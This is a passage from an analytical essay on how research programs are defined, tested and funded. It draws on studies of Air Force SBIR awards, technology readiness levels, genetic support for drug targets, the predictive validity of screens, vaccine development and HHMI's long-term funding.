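The difference between the two kinds of award is statistically significant for the first four outcomes. The only detectable benefit of conventional awards was that they helped firms win more SBIR awards, and that effect is only weakly significant in this sample. Some firms seem to live off such grants without ever selling anything to the military, which the Air Force wanted to avoid. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for the conventional awards.

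The open calls may have attracted better firms, since 9.7% of open applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of conventional applicants. Howell and colleagues give evidence against this as the explanation for the results. Adding controls for a firm's age, size and field of technology barely changes the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points.

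Their other result is the most relevant to how well a goal is defined, because it excludes the open calls. It compares conventional topics by how loosely they were specified, which the researchers measured by how much the proposals for each topic differed from one another. Winning an award on a tightly specified topic lowered a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was 7.4 points higher on a loosely specified topic, for a net gain of about 4 points.

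The study covers only six open competitions, against 328 conventional ones, and its estimates are imprecise. The gap for military contracts is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39, and it shrinks to 9.4 points in a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003. The study also measures outcomes for the firm rather than the technology, so a firm could win an open award for a drone and count as a success for later selling software to the Navy. Howell and colleagues reply, fairly, that bringing in new firms was a central aim of the reform, and that the military can't use a technology from SBIR without a further contract. But the study still doesn't show whether any firm's technology did what the proposal promised, which is the standard for delivery.

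### Specifying the goal and specifying the method

These results conflict less than they seem to. RAND asked whether a company that has chosen one expensive design knows what it will cost, while Howell and her co-authors asked whether a funder backing many small projects should decide in advance what to fund. The Air Force could give $50,000 to each of hundreds of firms and accept it if most produced nothing, but a company with one $175 million plant can't accept that plant's failure.

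The open awards also paid for a kind of front-end definition. The winner's main task, over three months, was to write a report on whether its product was feasible for a potential buyer in the Air Force, which meant working out the use, the customer and the main obstacles. The Air Force still got its definition before it paid for a prototype, but from people who knew the technology.

That suggests scoring the goal and the method separately. The goal is the result the funder wants, such as fewer HIV infections, and the method is a way of getting it, such as a vaccine with a particular active ingredient. The goal can be precise at the start even if the method is unknown. Inducement prizes, which promise money to whoever first meets a published target, rely on this. The plants in the RAND study needed a precise method as well, because a plant can't be built until its process has been decided.

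The Air Force study doesn't fully test this distinction, because the open calls left both the goal and the method to the firms. The Department of Energy's SBIR program, where Howell had earlier found strong positive effects, is the closest to a middle case. Its topics typically name a broad area, such as geothermal energy, and let firms decide what to build. Howell and colleagues suggest that this breadth may help explain why those grants did better than the Air Force's conventional ones, although the energy program also has more newcomers among its winners.

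Specifying a method too early does the most harm when the person writing the specification knows less about the options than the firms reading it. She asks for a better version of what she already has, and firms with other ideas don't apply. It also harms programs whose science is unsettled, because a detailed plan looks more reliable than it is. Merrow and colleagues warn that a careful, expensive estimate for a highly uncertain plant is no more accurate than a quick guess, but managers are more likely to believe it. A five-year chart of milestones for a mechanism that nobody has demonstrated has the same problem, and the program's staff may spend the five years defending it.

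When definition work turned up a technical question that research hadn't settled, some companies in the RAND study sensibly put off the full design until they had an answer. They sent the process back to the laboratory or asked for money to build a small pilot plant.

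## How mature the underlying science is

A company can send a process back to the laboratory only if someone notices that the science isn't ready. People often miss this because "mature" can mean at least three things:

- A known causal mechanism: researchers understand why the cause produces the effect.
- A working component: someone has built a part that does its job, at least on a laboratory bench.
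- A component proven in its setting: the part works where people will actually use it.

A technology can have any one of these without the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Physicists have understood since the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but no power station runs on fusion. Knowing the mechanism matters most when a program has to change something, such as the dose or the material, because researchers can then predict the effect.

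### The technology readiness scale

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to compare the maturity of very different technologies. The table slightly shortens the wording from *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) and applies each level to an aircraft-mounted laser that shoots down missiles.

| Level | What someone has done | What it would mean for the laser |
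|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principle | A strong beam of light heats metal at a distance |
| 2 | Formulated a concept | Engineers propose bursting a missile's fuel tank from the air |
| 3 | Proved the concept by analysis and experiment | A beam bursts a tank in a test |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory | The laser and its mirrors work on a bench |
| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment | The same parts work while cold and shaking |
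| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | The laser and aiming system work together in flight-like conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the real setting | An aircraft fires the laser at a missile in flight |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the actual system | The finished aircraft passes its tests |
| 9 | Used the system successfully | Crews use it on real missions |

Most of the scale concerns components and settings. Only the lowest levels cover mechanism, and a team can pass them by trial and error without understanding why its device works.

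The US military tried to build this laser. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), program officials said they had demonstrated all seven critical technologies in a relevant environment, which is roughly level 6. But the beam had to stay on one spot long enough to rupture the tank, and the aircraft's vibration could shake it off. GAO considered this a high risk until flight tests showed otherwise. The program office had also rated its beam-management system fully mature, then lowered the rating because nobody had demonstrated the system in a realistic environment. Readiness levels are therefore judgments, often made by people who want the program to continue.

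### Delays and cost overruns

Dubos, Saleh and Braun tested whether readiness at the start predicts delay, using data on 28 NASA programs. They averaged the levels of each program's components, weighted by cost, and dropped the decimals. If 60% of the money goes on parts at level 7 and 40% on parts at level 4, the average is 5.8 and the program counts as level 5. They then expressed each program's delay as a percentage of its original schedule:

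| Level at the start | Average delay | Delay predicted by their curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve is:

average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

Each extra level therefore cuts the expected delay by about 43%. The curve explains 94% of the variation among five averages, each based on about six programs, but individual programs varied much more. At every level at least one program finished almost on time, while a second curve, fitted to the worst cases, gives a delay of about 210% at level 4.

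Dubos and colleagues also suggest that a manager whose program starts at level 6 add 43% to the schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing within the extended time. This figure assumes that delays follow a bell curve and that the gap between the best and worst program is four standard deviations. In samples of six, the gap is typically closer to two and a half, which would raise the figure to about 51%. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) critiques their treatment of probability distributions, among other things.

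GAO found a similar pattern among weapons programs. Its 2007 review covered 62 programs, and only 16% had demonstrated all their critical technologies in a realistic environment when development began. Those programs ran less than a month late on average, while the others ran more than 20 months late. Development costs grew by 2.6% in programs with mature technologies and 32.3% in programs with immature ones. Programs that met the Pentagon's standard, which is one technology readiness level lower, averaged 8.4% cost growth.

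These cost figures depend a lot on how GAO averaged them. The headline numbers give more weight to expensive programs, so a few very large ones can dominate. A simple average gives 7% and 56%, an even bigger gap. But growth in total cost per weapon was under 1% against 30% with weighting and 21% against 31% without, so weighting makes that gap much larger. The mature group was also small, with only about ten programs even if the 16% refers to all 62.

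Later work supports the link between technology maturity and delay more than the link with cost. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, examined 32 weapon systems, eight each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint programs. Their preliminary results linked technology maturity to both delay and growth in unit cost. Katz continued the work in a dissertation and, with Conrow as a new co-author, in a journal article, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (2015). In the dissertation, systems that met GAO's standard for technology had smaller delays, but the earlier link with cost growth disappeared. Systems that met GAO's standard for design, based on the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had smaller delays and smaller cost growth. Katz found little evidence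 that meeting the Pentagon's lower standards made a difference.

The National Academies' *Design and Development* concluded that maturity at the start is a "critical determinant" of cost, schedule and performance. That seems about right for schedule. An obvious mechanism is late design changes, which become necessary when a laser turns out bigger than expected or someone has overlooked an impurity in a chemical plant.

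Some of the apparent benefit probably comes from choosing easier goals, though. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast track on which programs should finish within five years. Of 40 programs that joined from 2018 to 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, and nine that had several immature technologies made only limited progress in maturing them. GAO's example of success, the F-15EX, started at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years, but it is a new version of a fighter that first flew in 1972.

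As with NASA's budgets, the result also depends on which date counts as the program's start. Suppose one program spends five years maturing its laser and then five building the aircraft, while another does both at once and takes nine years against a plan of six. If the first program officially starts only after the laser works, it has no recorded delay, while the second is recorded as 50% late even though it finishes a year sooner. Maturing the laser first may still be cheaper, since a small laboratory team costs much less than a factory waiting for a part, but we can't tell that from figures on delay.

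### Genetic evidence and drug approval

Drug development offers many more cases and a more direct test of whether knowing a causal mechanism helps. Some people inherit a version of a gene that makes its protein less active, as a drug might. If they get less heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent heart disease in others. Geneticists can therefore learn something about a drug's likely effect before the drug exists.

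Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database. They counted a pair as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs. They then calculated:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that advance) ÷ (share of unsupported pairs that advance)

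Drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval as programs without it. This figure is the product of the ratios for each step in between. About 10% of drug programs that enter human trials win approval, and about 7% of the pairs of drug target and disease that have reached trials have genetic support, so the ratio implies success rates of roughly 23% with support and 9% without.

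The details suggest that much of the benefit comes from knowing what causes a disease. The ratio rose to 3.7 for evidence from a database of inherited diseases, most of which come from a fault in one gene, and it generally rose as researchers became more certain which gene was responsible. In most disease areas, genetic support helped least in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, and most in the later phases, which test whether the drug works. If genetic support were only a sign of a well-run company, it would probably help in the first phase too.

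The ratio exceeded 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas, and exceeded 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. Minikel and colleagues suspect that it is lower where drugs mostly relieve symptoms. This makes sense, because a doctor can relieve arthritis pain without knowing what causes arthritis. They couldn't find enough data on which drugs mostly relieve symptoms, so they counted how many diseases each target's drugs treat, since a painkiller helps with many conditions and a drug that attacks a disease's cause usually helps with few. Areas with more approved uses per target did have lower ratios.

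The calculation ignores whether a drug pushes a gene's activity in the helpful direction, and it excludes drug combinations. The developers of *ct-validation*, an open tool for this kind of analysis, point out that the calculation is hard to reproduce because the drug data are proprietary. The evidence is also retrospective. Geneticists discovered most of the supporting links after the drug programs had begun, so companies can't have given those programs extra money or care because of them. But retrospective evidence leaves it unclear how much a company would gain by choosing its targets this way from now on, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes of earlier studies.

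### Likely delivery and added value

A funder who follows this evidence will back mature science and see more of her programs deliver. She may still achieve little, because other funders can also see that those programs are safe. What she adds is:

value of the result × (chance of success with her money − chance without it)

A funder might be choosing between two hypothetical projects of equal cost and value. The one based on mature science has a 90% chance of success with her money and an 80% chance without it, because a company would probably take it on. The one based on immature science has a 20% chance with her money and a 2% chance without it. Her money adds 10 percentage points to the first and 18 to the second, so a rating based on maturity alone would favor the wrong project. Sarewitz and Nelson's preference for technologies with a standardized core has the same problem. But the ranking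 depends on her estimates. If the immature project's real chance with her money is 5%, she adds only 3 points, and the mature project is the better choice. People who like risky projects tend to overestimate such chances.

Minikel and colleagues found that mature opportunities in drug development are mostly not crowded. Genetically supported targets make up 4.8% of current programs and 4.2% of abandoned ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. If companies were all rushing toward these targets, the gap would be much larger. Companies have taken only about 1.1% of all supported pairs of gene and disease into human trials. Many of the rest may be impossible to reach with a drug, but that can't be the whole explanation, because companies had already tested 1,147 targets that had genetic support for at least one disease, and had tried only 373 of them for a supported disease.

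Crowding varies a lot within medicine, however. Drug-makers know how to block kinases, a family of enzymes, and drugs against 19 of the 25 kinases that promote cancer and have supporting evidence from tumors had reached human trials. A funder has to check how many others are working on a particular problem, because she can't infer this from the maturity of the field.

The best openings may be problems whose mechanism researchers understand but for which nobody has built a working component. Such openings can persist for a long time. Drug programs that started from a genetic finding reached their first trial an average of 13 years after it. Work on any single opening is still unlikely to succeed. Before 2020, large population studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only one was the target of an approved diabetes drug that had no stronger genetic evidence behind it. Of 19 genes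 that cause inherited forms of diabetes, four were targets of approved drugs.

Large companies partly avoid the trade-off by keeping safe and risky projects from competing with each other. The eight companies GAO assessed in *Defense Science and Technology* divide their technology work into an incremental portfolio, which improves existing products, and a disruptive one for riskier ideas.

### When a program has to create its own science

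Some programs can't wait for the science because nobody else is producing it. The readiness scale doesn't help them much, since even level 1 requires that someone has observed the basic principle. None of the NASA programs that Dubos and colleagues studied started below level 4. Extending their curve to level 1 gives a predicted delay of more than 470%, but no data support that number. Dubos and colleagues quote GAO's view that nobody can estimate how long a satellite will take while its critical technologies are in the early stages of discovery.

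In 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop immature technologies separately from programs meant to deliver quickly, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO had found that the military largely used its fast track to develop immature technologies, and that those programs had no other way to mature them. The same separation would suit a program that needs a new scientific principle, but someone has to fund the work between the early research and the delivery program.

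There seems to be little systematic evidence on which early signs show that researchers are close to finding a missing principle. The first nuclear reactor suggests that one sign is knowing why attempts fall short and correctly predicting what would help, which the robots stuck in Stanley and Lehman's maze could not do. In 1941 and 1942, Enrico Fermi's group stacked graphite and uranium in a series of test piles. They knew from theory that a chain reaction would sustain itself only if each fission caused more than one new fission on average. In the first pile, that number was more than a tenth too low. They also knew from theory that impurities were absorbing neutrons, so they obtained purer materials. The number rose above 1, and in December 1942 a full-size pile worked.

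A funder can ask researchers to write down what their theory predicts for a case they haven't tried, and what would make the effect disappear. If the predictions keep coming true, and other laboratories can turn the effect on and off in the same way, the principle is probably real. It's also a good sign when researchers can explain their failures well enough to avoid repeating them.

The size of the first effect may matter less than it seems. In the drug data, confidence about which gene was responsible predicted success, while the size of the gene's effect made no detectable difference. Minikel and colleagues think this is partly because an inherited variant may barely change a protein that a drug could block much more strongly. A small effect with a well-established cause may therefore deserve more money than a large one nobody can explain. Drug targets are a special case, but cold fusion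 is consistent with this. In 1989 two chemists reported far more heat than any known chemical reaction could explain, but other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce it.

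## Speed of feedback and quality of the success test

Fermi's group could correct its mistakes because each test pile soon gave them a measurement of the quantity that mattered. In this kind of feedback loop, researchers try something, measure the result and correct the next attempt. The cycle time is how long each loop takes. The predictive validity of the measurement is how closely it tracks the real goal, usually given as a correlation from 0 (the measurement doesn't help predict the outcome) to 1 (it predicts the outcome perfectly).

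Feedback can be fast without being informative. A teacher who gives a spelling quiz every morning quickly learns who can spell, but little about who can write an essay. A novelist gets excellent evidence on whether readers will buy her book, but only every few years. Program managers often have to give up some validity to get a faster test, so it helps to know how much is worth giving up.

### A model of drug screening

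Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model that answers this for drug discovery. They think it also applies to other searches in which good candidates are rare and people use cheap tests to narrow down a large field. It works like this:

1. A company starts with many candidate drugs. Each has a true clinical value, R, and only candidates above a high bar, r*, would succeed in patients.
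2. A screening test, such as an experiment on cells or mice, gives each candidate a score, Y.
3. Candidates that score above a threshold, y*, go on to the next stage. A company that wants a fixed number of them can set a higher threshold if it screens more candidates.
4. Y and R follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, which is the test's predictive validity.

What the company cares about is how many of the selected candidates are actually good:

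share of good picks = P(Y ≥ y* and R ≥ r*) ÷ P(Y ≥ y*)

Suppose that one candidate in 100 is good enough. The formula then gives these shares:

| Predictive validity | Picking the top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |

A company that uses a test of validity 0.4 to pick the top 1 in 1,000 candidates is right 14% of the time. Screening ten times as many candidates with the same test raises that to 21%, and screening a hundred times as many raises it to 28%. If the company instead screens the original number with a better test, it is right 23% of the time at a validity of 0.5 and 35% at 0.6.

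Screening more candidates does slightly better in the left-hand column, but improving the test does better as screens get larger. Scannell and Bosley looked at screens of up to ten million candidates per pick. Over much of that range, adding 0.1 to the correlation helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would see the increase in correlation as too small to distinguish from noise and the tenfold increase in screening as a big improvement.

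The same table shows how speed trades off against validity. A one-day test with a validity of 0.4 can screen 10,000 candidates in the time a ten-day test with a validity of 0.6 screens 1,000, but only 21% of its picks are good, compared with 35% for the slower test. If the slower test's validity were only 0.5, the two percentages would be almost equal.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test of validity 0.9, a company has to screen about 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it needs 33, and with three at 0.6 it needs 70, because each test also rejects some good candidates. A second test can make the picks worse if it mostly repeats the first and is only weakly related to clinical value.

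In antibiotic research, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, researchers in the 1930s got more from testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than companies got around 2000 from testing about ten million against isolated bacterial targets. The early researchers had an almost untouched field, which must have helped, but the companies tested more than ten thousand times as many compounds.

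The model might also help explain why research costs per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold from 1950 to 2010 while many laboratory methods became far cheaper. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best tests fall out of use because they succeed. Good models of stomach acid led to good ulcer drugs, so companies had little reason to keep using those models. Poor models of other diseases stayed in use because the diseases stayed uncured. This explanation is plausible, but their model only shows that a fall in average validity could have had such a large effect, and nobody measured whether validity fell.

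Scannell applies the same reasoning to AI in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, arguing that a system trained on data from poor biological models will mostly produce wrong answers faster.

### Parts that depend on one another

The screening model leaves out correction, since one candidate's failure doesn't improve the next. Engineers usually start with a working design, change something and keep the change if it helps. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model this kind of loop:

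1. Pick one component of the design at random.
2. Find every component that a change to it would affect. There are d of these, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose every component costs 0.1, and a random change gives each component it affects a new cost anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the change affects only one component, it lowers the cost 10% of the time. If it affects two, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. With three, the chance is 0.45%. The more components a change affects, the more likely it is that savings on one will be outweighed by increases in the others.

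After many attempts, the cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−α), where α = 1/(γ × d*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The design complexity, d*, equals d if every change affects the same number of components. Halving the cost takes 2^(γ × d*) times as many attempts as the team has already made. If γ is 1, the team needs twice as many when the components are independent (d* is 1), eight times as many when d* is 3, and about a thousand times as many when d* is 10.

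The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a machine with a thousand loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect each other.

Real designs are uneven, so a few components can become bottlenecks. Each component improves mainly through the change that affects it and disturbs the fewest others. The highest such number for any component is d*, which sets the pace of improvement for the whole technology. With one bottleneck, costs barely move for long periods and then drop suddenly. With several equally bad ones, progress is steadier. A funder should therefore be careful about cancelling a tightly coupled project just because it has stalled, though a hopeless project would look the same for a while.

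The model probably exaggerates the penalty for coupling because it assumes blind trial and error. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a good designer, who knows some science and remembers what failed, should do better. Their formula is also hard to test because γ is difficult to measure separately from d*. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study, supports the direction of the effect. It describes performance as improving exponentially over time, which fits the power law if the number of attempts also grows exponentially.

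The practical advice is to design components so that changing one affects few others. Coupling between components probably also slows each round of feedback, because engineers can't judge a new part until they have tested everything it affects.

### Vaccines with and without informative tests

Vaccine developers work under an unusual constraint. They give their product to healthy people, so they can't try out a dangerous idea and see what happens. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, asked whether the available tests explain why some diseases have vaccines and others don't. He sorted HIV/AIDS and 33 other diseases by whether researchers could safely learn from trials in people and whether they had useful animal models. Some of his examples are:

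| | Useful animal models | No useful animal models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe enough to learn in people | Influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid | Measles, mumps, rubella, chickenpox |
| Too dangerous to learn in people | Polio, hepatitis A and B, rabies, yellow fever | AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis, dengue |

The ten diseases in the bottom-right group had no vaccine or only a weak one. Most of the others had a vaccine. Syphilis and chlamydia were among the exceptions, and Yaqub thinks antibiotics reduced the need for vaccines against them. Measles had no good animal model, but because most people recover from it, researchers could refine a vaccine in human trials. Lack of money doesn't explain the HIV result, since funders were spending almost $1 billion a year on the search for a vaccine.

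One weakness is that Yaqub sorted the diseases after the outcomes were known. If a vaccine protects monkeys and then people, monkeys will look like a good model in hindsight. The history of diphtheria, polio and yellow fever is stronger evidence. All three started in the most difficult group and moved out of it when researchers developed better animal models, and vaccines came afterwards. But some of the same laboratory techniques may also have helped researchers make the vaccines, so better testing may not fully explain their success.

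Later events mostly fit the pattern. Yaqub had put Ebola among the diseases with useful animal models, and regulators approved a vaccine in 2019. Regulators have also approved vaccines for dengue, which was in the difficult group, but the first one turned out to increase the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue.

HIV drugs target the same virus as the vaccines and had similarly poor animal models, but doctors could test early drugs on desperately ill patients, who accepted severe side effects and a high chance of failure. Combinations of these drugs now keep the virus at undetectable levels. Being able to learn from patients surely helped, though a drug may also simply be easier to make than a vaccine.

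A test can also be informative without being realistic. Monkeys don't normally catch polio, but injecting the virus into their brains paralyzed them, so researchers could easily see whether a vaccine had worked. Chimpanzees can catch HIV but don't develop AIDS, so researchers can use them to test whether a vaccine prevents infection, but not whether it slows the disease.

Yaqub also distinguishes tests that only validate a product from experiments that show how to redesign it. A large trial may show that a vaccine fails without revealing why. Researchers learn more about the cause by changing one condition at a time in simple models and then moving to more realistic ones. HIV researchers built hybrid viruses that cause an AIDS-like illness in monkeys within a year, whereas HIV often takes about ten years to cause AIDS in people. This made feedback much faster, but laboratories used different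 viruses and monkey species, so they often couldn't compare results. Nobody knew how well the results would apply to people either.

### How tests mislead

For decades, cancer researchers used a quick test that favored the wrong drugs. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. The cells grew fast, which kept experiments short. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The screens found drugs that worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukemia but did little for most patients with advanced cancer.

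Scannell and colleagues point out that researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how a cancer responds to these drugs. The test was valid for a small group of cancers, but it was a mistake to rely on it for the rest.

Repeating a test doesn't fix this kind of error. In a simulation, Scannell and Bosley split each test's result into a part that reflects clinical value and a part that reflects only the test itself. The second part can be just as repeatable as the first. For example, a drug that kills fast-growing cells will kill them again when the test is repeated, but the matching results aren't evidence of how it affects slow-growing tumors.

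The problem gets worse when the test becomes the target, because people then improve the part of the score that has nothing to do with the goal, as seems to have happened with patents in China. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, describes companies spending millions on animal studies of cancer drugs even though they know these studies predict human results poorly. They do it largely because doctors and patients expect good animal results before joining a trial. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized trials in people, and reaching a trial is much easier than passing one.

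Managers can make a similar mistake without anyone gaming the test. They can count how many compounds a laboratory screened this month, but they can only make an educated guess at the test's predictive validity. A manager who rewards the number of compounds screened will tend to get more screening and worse tests.

For some goals, the real result comes too late to guide the work. One proposed HIV vaccine would have used a weakened live virus, and critics worried that it might still cause AIDS, but after thirty years instead of ten. Ruling this out would take a thirty-year trial, which could easily be inconclusive. A vaccine meant to delay AIDS would also be hard to test, because doctors would have to offer drugs to anyone infected during the trial, and the drugs would hide much of the vaccine's effect.

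### Judging a test in advance

A funder can rarely measure a test's predictive validity before she has to decide, because it can take decades to learn whether the test was any good. According to Scannell and colleagues, it takes hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence, and companies test only a tiny share of candidates in people. Those few have also passed the screen, so nobody finds out how many of the rejected candidates would have worked.

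She can still ask experts for a number and a range, such as "probably 0.7, and almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.8". That is easier to check later than "four out of five". Scannell and colleagues recommend breaking the question into smaller ones:

- Which parts of the real problem does the test reproduce, and which does it leave out?
- Does it measure success in the same way as the final trial?
- Are the experiments large enough, and protected against bias?
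- Where does the test stop being reliable?

For animal models of Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set the criteria and then a week or two to assess each model. That effort is small compared with the possible gain. In their calculations for a large drug company, raising the validity of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials.

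Researchers can also check a test on cases with known answers. An industry group developing laboratory tests for liver damage proposed running them on drugs known to harm the liver and on safer drugs from the same classes. A test that can't tell the two groups apart is unlikely to do better with a new drug.

If no good test exists, building one may be the best first step. Companies had no practical way to develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly until researchers got its genetic material to copy itself in cultured cells. Companies could then screen and improve drugs quickly, and those drugs transformed treatment. Yaqub still listed hepatitis C among the diseases that are difficult to vaccinate against, because a good test for a drug may be little help in predicting whether a vaccine will protect people.

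### Testing a part and testing the whole

Most programs test parts long before they can test the whole, and they usually judge each test by how well it predicts the next one. In drug discovery, a cell test looks good if the compounds it picks do well in mice, and a mouse test looks good if its picks do well in early human trials. An early test can predict the next one well and still be a poor guide to clinical value. Suppose the cell test has a correlation of 0.9 with the mouse test, and the mouse test has a correlation of 0.4 with clinical value. If the cell test correlates with clinical value only through what it shares with the mouse test, that correlation is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The team running the cell test would still see excellent results for years, because it would be comparing them with the mouse test.

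Part of the remedy is to ask whether each milestone measures a component's performance or the goal itself. A perfect score on a component test shows only that the component meets its specification. The specification may still be wrong, or the parts may interfere with one another.

The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, shows how much damage a flawed test can do. Its makers checked the main mirror with an extremely precise optical instrument, but they had assembled the instrument with one lens about a millimeter out of place, so they polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape. Two cruder instruments had detected the error, but the engineers trusted the more precise one. NASA had also decided against a full optical test of the assembled telescope on the ground, mainly because of the cost. It first tested the whole telescope in orbit, and three years passed before astronauts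 could install a correction.

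## Funding terms, interruptions and cancellation

When the first informative result is years away, a researcher will start the work only if she expects to still have funding when it arrives. Funding terms therefore affect what people attempt as well as what they finish. The economist Gustavo Manso built a model of innovation that shows how.

### Why tolerate early failure?

A researcher in the model works for two periods and chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, she can use it again. Here is an example with invented numbers:

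- The familiar method succeeds half the time in each period.
- The new method has a 36% chance of being good, in which case it always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails.
- If the new method fails in the first period, she goes back to the familiar one.

With the familiar method, she can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success. With the new one, she can expect 0.36 in the first period and 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68 in the second, or 1.04 successes in total, so the new method is slightly better.

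If the funder ends the grant after an early failure, the familiar method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes on average and the new one gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so she does better with the familiar method.

A bonus for early success also pushes her toward the familiar method, because she earns it 50% of the time with that method and 36% with the new one. If the funder instead guarantees funding for both periods and rewards only success in the second, she earns the reward 68% of the time with the new method and still 50% with the familiar one. The model combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for later success because someone who does nothing never earns the reward.

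The funder has to keep the promise even when she would like to break it. After a failure, she might get better results by funding someone else, but if researchers expect her to do that, they will choose safer projects from the start. Frequent advice also helps because it lets researchers drop bad ideas sooner.

### The Howard Hughes study

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among elite biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change topic at any time. If it drops them, it keeps paying for two more years. The standard NIH grant, the R01, typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and stopped at once if the NIH didn't renew it.

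HHMI seems to be as tolerant of early failure as it claims. It dropped about 16% of the scientists in the study at their first review and 28% of the rest at their second. Publishing more highly cited papers improved their chances of renewal only at the second review.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995. HHMI had no list of runners-up, so the researchers compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still relied mainly on grants such as the NIH's. They estimated each scientist's chance, p, of getting an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory and other traits. They then weighted each prize winner by p ÷ (1 − p), so that those who most resembled HHMI's choices counted most. A prize winner with a 20% chance had a weight of 0.25, and one with a 60% chance had a weight of 1.5. The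 researchers dropped four HHMI scientists who were too accomplished to match with anyone, and 45 prize winners whom HHMI was very unlikely to choose.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the method. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages:

| Method | All papers | Papers in the most-cited 5% | Papers in the most-cited 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing scientists, no weights | +52% | +108% | +162% |
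| Comparing scientists, with weights | +25% | +67% | +126% |
| Comparing changes over time, no weights | +19% | +34% | +44% |
| Comparing changes over time, with weights | +39% | +55% | +97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the last row, because it adjusts for recorded traits and also removes fixed differences between people, such as talent. Its 95% confidence interval for the most-cited 1% is still wide, from about 23% to 215%.

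HHMI scientists also published roughly a third more flops, which the study defined as papers that ranked lower in citations than anything their author had published before the appointment. Part of the increase is because they published more papers of every kind. With the same weights, flops rose by about 37% and total output by about 25%, and the figure for flops is only weakly significant.

They also changed topics more. The keywords on their papers from before and after the appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

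The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments, and their rates diverged only after four or five years. Anyone who evaluated the program at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that it had no effect.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

The blog Nintil argues that it may be. Before their appointments, HHMI scientists averaged 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The traits used for the weighting explain only about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. HHMI's judges studied the candidates closely, so they may have seen promise that a publication count misses. Some of the prize winners with equally good records may have had a few lucky years, after which their results fell back to normal.

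Azoulay and colleagues can answer some of this. The two weighted groups had followed similar paths before the appointments, and similar juries had chosen both. The rise in flops is also hard to explain if HHMI just picks scientists who would have succeeded anyway. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply. Nintil replies that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate that sort of person. Azoulay and colleagues admit they can't rule out that the judges were good at spotting future pioneers.

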